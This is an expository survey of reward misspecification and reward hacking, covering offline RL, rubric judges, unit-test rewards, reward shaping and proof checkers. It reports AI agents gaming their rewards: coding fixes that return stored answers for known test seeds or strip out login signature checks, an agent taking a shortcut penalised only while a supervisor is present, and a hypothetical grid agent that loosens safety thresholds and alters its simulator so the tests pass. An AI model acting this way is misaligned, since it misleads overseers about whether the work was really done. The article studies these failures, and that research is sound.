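These errors can all occur in familiar situations. Local streets carry traffic every day and may be well represented in the city's data, but they don't count towards the score. In the glucose simulation, the agent minimised medical risk, while the researchers imagined a patient who wanted the lowest total cost. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and treatment cost more overall with the larger network. At the study's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so.

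Five of the nine rewards led to a fall in the intended reward: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong measure, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show which type of flaw is worst in general. Whether a flaw does harm also depends on the amount of optimisation. The Atari reward with wrong weights appears among the harmless ones, but the intended score eventually fell when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer.

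The correlations in these simulations suggest that the help-desk example is plausible. Pan and colleagues computed them from 30 runs per agent and found that the designed and intended rewards were positively correlated in all but one task, including tasks where hacking occurred. In the exception, the designed reward was average speed and the intended reward was based on commute time.

They also tested whether distance from a trusted policy reveals a bad one. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a policy that people had judged acceptable. They measured how often a detector scored a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector reached 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. These results suggest that distance alone is an unreliable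 sign of harm, though they don't directly test the χ² divergence because the detectors compared actions rather than occupancies.

The people who supply the judgements are a further source of error in reward models. If five raters each make mistakes 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If a shared mistaken belief leads all five to make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the label look certain.

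Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a systematic error of this sort in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People tend to prefer situations likely to lead to something good later. The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that they judge only what has happened so far, so it treats a promising situation as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare steps that begin in the same state, and their comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant, instead of its reward, even with unlimited data.

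Their example has three states, which could represent everyday life (reward 0), revising for an exam (−1) and passing it (20). An agent that tries to leave everyday life has a 0.1 probability of succeeding at each step. Once revising, it can pass the exam or keep revising, and it returns to everyday life after a pass. The best policy earns 19 points per cycle, and a cycle takes 12 steps on average, so it earns about 1.6 points per step. Relative to everyday life, the long-run value of revising is 15.8 and that of passing is 18.4. If the agent treats these values as rewards, it gets 15.8 per step by revising forever but about 2.9 by taking exams. It therefore revises forever and earns an intended reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

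The raters in this example are perfectly consistent, and their comparisons cover every state. Designers can make the same mistake by hand when they add points for intermediate steps to speed up learning, which Marklund and colleagues describe as common.

### Recent cases in language model training

Rubric rewards combine a written rule with a fitted model. The rule is a checklist of weighted criteria for each question, and the fitted model is a language model that judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubric rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others,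 and checked both against a panel of three frontier models.

Even on the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, according to the panel's majority. For each new version of the model during training, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge newly credited. With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

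The types of mistake hardly changed as training went on, so training mostly made existing mistakes more frequent. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

The rubrics were also at fault, so a better judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, after training with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on avoiding errors and unwanted content.

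This fault, too, was partly visible before training, since the original model met only about half of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content. But answers also became much longer during training, so some of the decline may come from answers unlike those the original model wrote. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence about the rubrics' imbalance is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a weighting error in medical rubrics. When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with extra advice. In one example, the instruction to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. After training, the model's answers met more of the rubric but did worse than the untrained model's answers on separate criteria from physicians. The researchers then grouped the rubric's criteria, without changing their wording,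 so that related ones had to be met together. This recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

Unit tests are a purely written reward. A coding agent earns a point if its fix for a bug passes the project's tests, but the tests often cover too few inputs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined trajectories that other researchers had used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each trajectory because its fix passed the tests. Rajan took 873 trajectories whose code differed from the reference fix and ran both fixes on more inputs. For 19.4% of these trajectories, the two fixes gave different results on a case that the bug report describes.

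Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model's review gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the cases. One wrong fix recognised the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. Another removed signature checks from a login service. Here the faulty behaviour was certainly in the data, because Rajan found it there.

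That will not be true of every failure of a test-based reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the tests, which let wrong fixes through by accident, from active exploitation, as when an agent finds the official fix on the internet. Data from an agent without internet access would include wrong fixes that passed by accident, but no cases of an agent finding the official fix online.

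For answer length, the error begins with the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models favour structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%, and traces such biases to patterns in their training data. In tests on school mathematics, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewards verbosity, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise it.

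Correcting for length can also cause a different error. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token, using four random seeds per setting. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level.

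The original model therefore got about 44% of these questions wrong, and its answers were usually worded confidently. It almost certainly produced some confident wrong answers already, and the penalty made them more common.

A faulty reward can even favour what a model already does before any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden one for what the designers intended. In one of them, the visible reward penalises a dangerous shortcut only while a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden one. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap widened.

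### When good data make up for a wrong reward

A wrong reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms (ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer). The tasks included controlling simulated walking robots and robot arms. In one task, a one-legged robot called the hopper should move forward quickly without falling. ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better at this than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

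A grid world much like Rob's map shows how this can happen. The agent was meant to reach a key and avoid lava, and the log came from a mediocre policy. The recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest trajectories in the log were the successful ones. A pessimistic learner assigns a low value to whatever would have happened after a recording stopped, so it prefers trajectories that continue. It learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that copied the log failed.

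Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising its given reward without leaving the support of the data. The outcome then depends on how bad a policy can be within that support.

Their definition of positive data bias measures this. It uses a set of possible rewards, which need not include the intended one. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if, for every reward in the set, every policy that solves the constrained problem to within a margin δ comes within ε + O(δ) of the best policy under the intended reward. The O(δ) term is an error that shrinks in proportion to δ. Data from an optimal policy are infinitely biased, because a policy can stay in support only by acting optimally.

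The main theorem shows that if the data have a positive bias and the density ratio of the best policy is finite, a pessimistic learner finds a nearly optimal policy whichever reward from the set it receives. It also rarely leaves the support of the data. Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data are suitably biased.

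The experiments also show the limits of this protection. In the datasets for halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, every trajectory has 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Unless the data came from an expert, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had collected the data. In one halfcheetah dataset that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour, with scores from 0 to nearly 100, performance fell further the more the reward differed from the true one. The same weakness appeared in mixed datasets for the hopper and for another walking robot, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor.

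For the hopper and the other walking robot, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each recording that ended in a fall. This probably helped the learner do well even with wrong rewards, because a fall then looks like a departure from the data, which a pessimistic learner avoids.

Success inside good data is weak evidence that a reward is right. If Rob's log contains only careful trips to the target, a pessimistic learner may drive well with Alice's reward, with zeros or with her reward reversed. Alice can check this by training again on deliberately wrong rewards. If the results are just as good, the original success shows that the data were good and is almost no evidence about her reward. Li and colleagues recommend this check for comparing algorithms. They also use it to estimate data bias, dividing the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score obtained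 with a wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst score with a wrong reward is 80, the estimate is 100/20 = 5. Computing it requires some way to measure performance by the intended reward.

Broader data can also make a wrong reward more harmful. If Alice adds hundreds of reckless trips across lava to the log, those routes enter the data's support, and Rob's behaviour then depends on the reward her rule assigns to lava. The extra data would allow a better policy if the reward were correct, but if it is faulty, they remove the protection the narrow log provided.

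Conversely, Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour if the data are biased against what the user wants. For example, they say that new reward labels could not easily correct gender and racial biases in data.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) partly supports this view. It describes an offline method that learns from patients' preferences, which the researchers tested by reversing the labels on a growing share of the data. In simulation, performance fell significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The method was therefore robust to partial errors, but the data did not fully make up for a completely reversed reward.

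*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) finds a similar limit in simulated driving. Simple reward labels were good enough in easy scenes, but agents needed better ones where obstacles hid pedestrians. Results also differed between algorithms, and one learned aggressive driving from the labels.

Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models also improved substantially when trained on spurious rewards. That training was not offline, so the explanation may differ, but the gains are equally weak evidence that the rewards were good.

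### How far inspection of the data can help

Someone who relies on data support can accept all this and reply that errors in covered cases are at least possible to find. The company can read some of the tickets marked as duplicates in its log and correct the rule, but nobody can find the lava error by reading a log that contains no lava.

This is a good reply when errors are fairly common and there is an independent way to check them. Code is the best example because you can run it. Rajan's procedure took 324 wrong fixes from the coding agent's training data and, for each one, looked for a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. It found such a test for 290 of them.

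Rare errors take much more reading to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a false duplicate, the company has to read about 300 random tickets. For the same chance of seeing an error with frequency q, it has to read about 3/q tickets, which is about 30,000 for an error that occurs once in 10,000. These estimates assume that the reader recognises the error when it appears.

A better strategy is to start with the cases that have the highest designed reward, since the agent will seek them out. In the help-desk log, every ticket with a score of +2 is a false duplicate, so reading just one reveals the problem. But this works only because the loophole outscores honest work. With unit tests, a wrong fix that passes gets the same point as a correct one, so sorting by score does not separate them.

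The results of an inspection also depend on who does it. Rajan asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests of 49 coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A clean result from a weak inspector therefore gives little assurance if a stronger agent will train on the reward. The agent's size matters too. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, small networks let the car merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it, so a log from the small networks might contain hardly any examples of the bad behaviour.

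Language models make it possible to inspect far more cases, but they add their own mistakes. Rajan discarded new tests that the correct fix failed, then used a model to predict whether the remaining tests would block known wrong fixes. Of the 42 tests that the model predicted would work, 16 did not.

Errors that raters share are the hardest to find this way, because the inspectors may share them too. In the exam example, anyone who thinks revision is valuable will see nothing wrong with the high score for revising. *BA-DPO* (2026) offers a statistical correction for biased raters, which treats the bias as an additive term on a declared attribute of the answer and removes that term. But somebody has to name the attribute first, so the method can't remove a bias nobody has noticed.

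Even after people find a bias, the same data may not show whether they have fixed it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that any score computed on a fixed set of audit answers can be identical whether a correction succeeds, moves the bias to another feature or makes the final policy worse. This is true even if the score uses the true reward for each answer, because the outcome also depends on the policy from which training starts, which the audit answers may not reveal.

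In one test, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four had a larger length bias than before.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they also examine answers from the optimised policies before and after the correction. Researchers need to measure the intended reward on those answers, along with other features the correction might have affected, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found no complete report of these measurements for any of them. Even a complete report would cover only the features that researchers chose to measure.

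## Judging the reward outside the covered region

Reading a log can reveal a designed reward's errors only in situations the log contains. The reward can still be right elsewhere, but any reason to think so has to come from something other than data.

### Rules that define the goal

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. In Go, it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions, so almost every game soon reaches one that nobody has seen before. The reward is as correct there as in a well-known opening, because the rules define what counts as a win. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi this way without any human games.

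In Go, only the final result is correct by definition. During a game, the program also relies on a neural network's estimate of who is ahead. Training fits that estimate to past games, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar positions, just as a reward model can. If the designer wants something besides winning, such as an opponent that beginners can learn from, the rules no longer define the intended reward.

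### Checkers that test the property itself

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. A designer can give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof of a given statement and 0 for anything else. The proof doesn't have to resemble earlier ones, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof. Passing unit tests doesn't give the same assurance that a program is correct, because the tests try only the inputs somebody chose.

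In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform, the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs.

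Nobody could read the whole proof carefully, and the checker is meant to make that unnecessary. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. If the checker works, a reader who wants to know what Claude proved needs to understand only that line and the definitions it uses, however strange the rest of the proof is.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

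Designers often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster. This is called shaping, and a careless bonus can change what the agent learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

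Klassen reduces the problem to a few squares in a row. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It therefore gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and if it can repeat this forever, it will eventually collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

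The designer can fix this by subtracting the bonus when the agent steps back. Each square is given a number called its potential, here 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the designer adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the bonus is

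F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential and γ the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

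The bonuses therefore change the total for every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount. In a state s, every action's value falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The argument works for any starting state, including those that no agent has visited. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof's conditions. If a task can end, the standard requirement is that the potential be zero in every state where it ends. Suppose touching lava ends Rob's trip, and Alice has given a lava square beside the target a potential of 9. Rob can finish there and keep the bonus, because no later step takes it back. The basic proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. If it changes, the bonus has to use the new potential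 for s′ and the old one for s.

The exam example from the previous section shows how much the form of a bonus matters. An agent that treated the long-run value of revising, 15.8, as a reward at every step revised forever. If that value were instead used as a potential, with each change in potential added to the intended reward, the agent would get a bonus of 15.8 once, when it starts revising, and no bonus for continuing (with no discounting). Passing the exam would add another 2.6, and returning to everyday life would subtract all 18.4. The bonuses cancel over each cycle, so taking exams remains the best policy.

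Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who adds such a bonus therefore needs that knowledge, and often has to get it from data.

Shaping also doesn't fix faults in the original reward. If Alice's rule has no penalty for lava, a potential-based bonus won't supply one. The theorem doesn't guarantee quick learning either. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed depends on the choice of potential, so an agent trained only briefly may behave quite differently with and without the bonus.

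### What these cases have in common

Each of these rewards comes with an argument that it equals the intended reward, or preserves its ranking of policies, throughout a stated domain. The domain is every finished game for Go, every proof of one particular statement for Lean, and, for shaping that meets the conditions on the potential, every state of the environment. None of the arguments depends on how often a situation appears in a log, so an empty log does not weaken them.

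Most designed rewards have no such argument, and reward models usually don't either. For example, a traffic engineer who rewards average speed cannot show from the definition of speed that commutes will get shorter. A penalty that Alice wrote for lava before any robot had touched it may well be right, but that depends on her judgement.

### How a proved reward can still be wrong

A formal statement can fail to express what its author meant. Suppose a designer wants a sorting program and rewards the agent for a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is easy. The designer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker cannot detect the omission, because it only checks the proof against the statement.

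People have to catch such mistakes. On the Lean community's forum, Topaz, Litt and Poiroux (2025) discussed a project in which an AI agent had turned written mathematics into Lean. Another participant asked how the team made sure that the Lean definitions and theorems matched the originals. Poiroux answered that they had checked the critical statements by hand and adapted some of them. The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and familiar, but a specification for an operating system or a bank's software may run to many pages, and a reader can miss an omission much more easily.

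The checker can be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) documents a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 fixed it. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with Anthropic's proof. But if an agent trained on a reward for accepted proofs stumbles on such a bug, the training will reinforce exploiting it.

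A log of honest proofs would contain no example of this exploit, so the reward failed outside the data, where it had seemed safe. Unfamiliarity would have been a useful warning, since a very short proof is suspicious when the genuine one takes 13 million lines. The sensible response is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker, because rejecting every unusual proof would also have rejected the genuine one.

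The designer may also want more than correctness. Mathematicians could learn from Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995. If the designer wants a proof that people can understand, a reward for acceptance leaves out most of that aim, and an agent that optimises the reward has no reason to be brief or clear. Similarly, a program that has been proved correct may be too slow to use.

### The cost of distrusting everything unfamiliar

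In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Dai and colleagues' threshold for tokens, also one in 10,000, would have excluded a move that rare. Excluding it was unnecessary to protect the reward, because the rules of Go determine the winner however unusual the moves are.

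A penalty for unusual answers can do harm in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward is used to pick one. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and a reliable checker identifies correct solutions. With 512 independent attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker will find it. The penalty can't improve the checker's choice and may lead to a correct answer being rejected. With a fallible reward model, however, more attempts also mean more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

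Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for a way to keep the benefit of choosing among many answers when the reward model is fallible. They object to an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which limits the χ² divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the language model's ordinary distribution. They argue that this limit penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not they exploit a fault in the reward model, and so rejects some that are better than usual.

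Their alternative, which they call caution, scores each answer separately. It takes the internal features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers and trains a second, smaller network to predict them. The training uses ordinary answers from the language model and needs no labels. The second network should predict well for answers like those and badly for others. The penalty for an answer is its squared prediction error:

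adjusted score = r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where r̂ is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, T the features, P the prediction and λ the strength of the penalty. Researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to make agents explore, under the name of curiosity. Here it counts against the answer.

The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 attempts per question. The intended reward was a correct final answer. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of attempts and then at 512.

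| Test | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination's peak accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of the reward model alone. At 512 attempts, the gap was 9.6 points. The paper reports relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but the larger figure appears to compare the combination's best result with the reward model's result at 512 attempts. Caution did not fully prevent the decline, and the combination's accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

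On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was so unreliable that using its scores made the results worse, even with the penalty. This is good evidence for distrusting a fitted reward outside its data.

The paper gives weaker evidence that caution can separate good unusual answers from bad ones. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. In another, caution moved a correct answer from 976th to first. Only the correct answer had the final line that the instructions required. Yu and colleagues suggest that caution helps on easier problems partly by filtering out badly formatted answers. A hand-written check of the last line could also filter out some of those answers.

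Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of features. When Yu and colleagues used features from a randomly initialised network, the best accuracy at 512 attempts was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's own features. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on the features they were meant to learn, but they gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

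Caution still penalises unfamiliarity, though only when the unfamiliarity affects the features the reward model computes. A correct solution that takes an entirely new approach could lose points for being new. The main experiments don't directly compare caution with the χ² method, so they don't show whether the χ² method is more conservative. Caution also needs a reward model to supply its features. If the reward were a written rule, someone would have to choose another network to supply them, and the results above would not carry over.

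Yu and colleagues also prove that cautious selection outperforms ordinary best-of-N selection in a simplified setting where answers are points drawn from a normal distribution and both rewards are linear. The reward model is exactly right along some directions, which the predictor has learned, and may be arbitrarily wrong along the others. The advantage of caution then grows at least in proportion to √(log N). But they assume that the intended reward does not depend on the unfamiliar directions. This assumption fails when something new is valuable, as AlphaGo's move was, and the penalty can then cause it to be rejected.

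### The case against optimising any fixed reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much more pessimistic argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a reward that depends only on outcomes, where an outcome is the whole course of events that follows. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Their theorem applies whether the designer wrote the proxy by hand or fitted it to data.

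Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. An agent with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over. An agent that understands its environment but maximises an arbitrary reward can do far worse, because it can change the world to suit that reward. They define a catastrophe as an average intended reward below a threshold V†, which lies between the levels these two agents achieve.

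Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the intended reward to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the intended reward when a capable agent maximises the best proxy that contains no information about the designer's wishes. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins with the given probabilities of heads. p is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the single outcome it can achieve most reliably.

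The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. A proxy that ranks one good outcome at the top is no use if the agent can't attain it, so the proxy must rank other good outcomes highly too. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million such outcomes.

The bound depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The choices in 57,000 preference pairs can supply at most 57,000 bits, which is far less, although the human text a language model is trained on also carries information about what people want.

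Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be vastly larger. For an example coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, the requirement is the number of bits needed to narrow all outcomes down to a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. A terabyte would be needed only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

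The theorem also assumes that the intended reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could still be enormous, and leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

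This assumption explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the examples of Go and Lean. The rules of Go can fit on a page and determine the result of every game only because the results follow a pattern. If each finished game had an independent, random reward, no short rule could match them all. The disagreement is therefore about how far people's wishes for the world follow patterns that a designer can write down or a model can learn.

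Whether the reward can be trusted also depends on what the agent can do. The argument for Lean covers the text of a proof, not the steps an agent takes to produce it. If the agent can only submit text, producing a proof involves little more than the text itself. If it can also buy computers or alter the checker, an accepted proof is compatible with many possible outcomes, some of them terrible. Marklund and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such tricks in advance.

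A third theorem by Marklund and colleagues shows that an imperfect proxy can still help an agent that is penalized, as measured by KL divergence, for moving away from an uninformed policy. However little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some strength of penalty give a better result than the uninformed policy alone, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists but gives no way to find it. They also suggest letting the designer correct the proxy while the agent is acting, but their theorems assume a fixed proxy and so do not cover this.

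## Checking whether the features that matter were covered

Few designed rewards come with a proof, but most have a simple structure. Alice's rule scores a square by a few of its properties, called features, rather than giving every square on every map its own score. This suggests a more lenient test than data support. A new situation would be safe to score if every feature the reward depends on varied in the data, even if the combination is new. For example, if a delivery robot's log has many rainy trips and many night trips, the log may show how much each condition matters, even if the robot has never driven through heavy rain at night.

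### The uncertainty width

The simplest reward of this kind is linear. A situation has a list of feature values φ, the rule has a list of weights w, and the reward is w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … . Suppose nobody knows the weights, and a learner estimates them from labelled observations by ridge regression, which looks for the best fit while pulling all the weights slightly towards zero. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, measure the remaining uncertainty about a new case φ by

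width = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

The matrix Λ adds up how much of each feature and each mixture of features the observations contain. The ridge term λ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero, and I is the identity matrix. Jin and colleagues' offline learner subtracts β times the width from each estimate, where β grows with the number of features and steps. The weights predict only the reward when there is a single decision, but in tasks with many steps they must also include the value of what follows.

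With λ = 1, the width is the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about the new case's reward, provided that the initial uncertainty about each weight is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the labels have noise of the same size. If each feature marks one kind of square, the width after n visits to that kind of square is 1/√(n + 1), almost the same as the count-based penalty. Rob visited grass 175 times and never visited lava, so the width is 0.08 for grass and 1 for lava.

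The table assumes 1,000 observations, a ridge term of 1, and familiar features scaled so that their squares average 1.

| New case | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Three units out on each of two familiar, uncorrelated features | 9/1,001 + 9/1,001 | 0.13 |
| One unit of a feature that was always zero in the data | 1/1 | 1 |
| Two sensors that always agreed in the data, agreeing again | 2/2,001 | 0.03 |
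| The same two sensors, disagreeing | 2/1 | 1.41 |

The first row shows why the test is appealing. If the two features are independent and follow a bell curve, only about two cases in a million exceed three units on both, so the data almost certainly contain nothing similar to the new case. A test that counts similar cases would reject it, but the width is small because 1,000 observations determine both weights well.

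The test also works much better than a convex hull when there are many features. A case with a value of 1 on each of 100 uncorrelated features has a width of √(100/1,001), or 0.32. Keeping the width constant requires data only in proportion to the number of features, whereas the amount a hull test needs grows exponentially.

The width of 1 for the unseen feature, by contrast, is just the uncertainty that the learner assumed at the start, and it depends on the feature's units. If the feature is a distance recorded in centimetres instead of metres, the width becomes 100. A large width therefore shows that the data contain no information about a feature, but it doesn't show how wrong the reward is.

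### Sensors that always agreed

Suppose Rob has a camera and a moisture sensor, and each reports +1 for grass and −1 for anything else. On the training map they always agree, so the data determine the sum of the two sensors' weights but not how it is divided between them. Weights of −0.2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and −0.2, or −5 and 4.8. On wet dirt, where the sensors disagree, these weights give very different scores.

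Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind do not solve it. After a million observations in which the sensors agree, the width for cases in which they disagree is still 1.41. Adding ten labelled cases of disagreement would reduce it to 0.31.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on it can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. The reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal, but a reward model can confuse two features in the same way.

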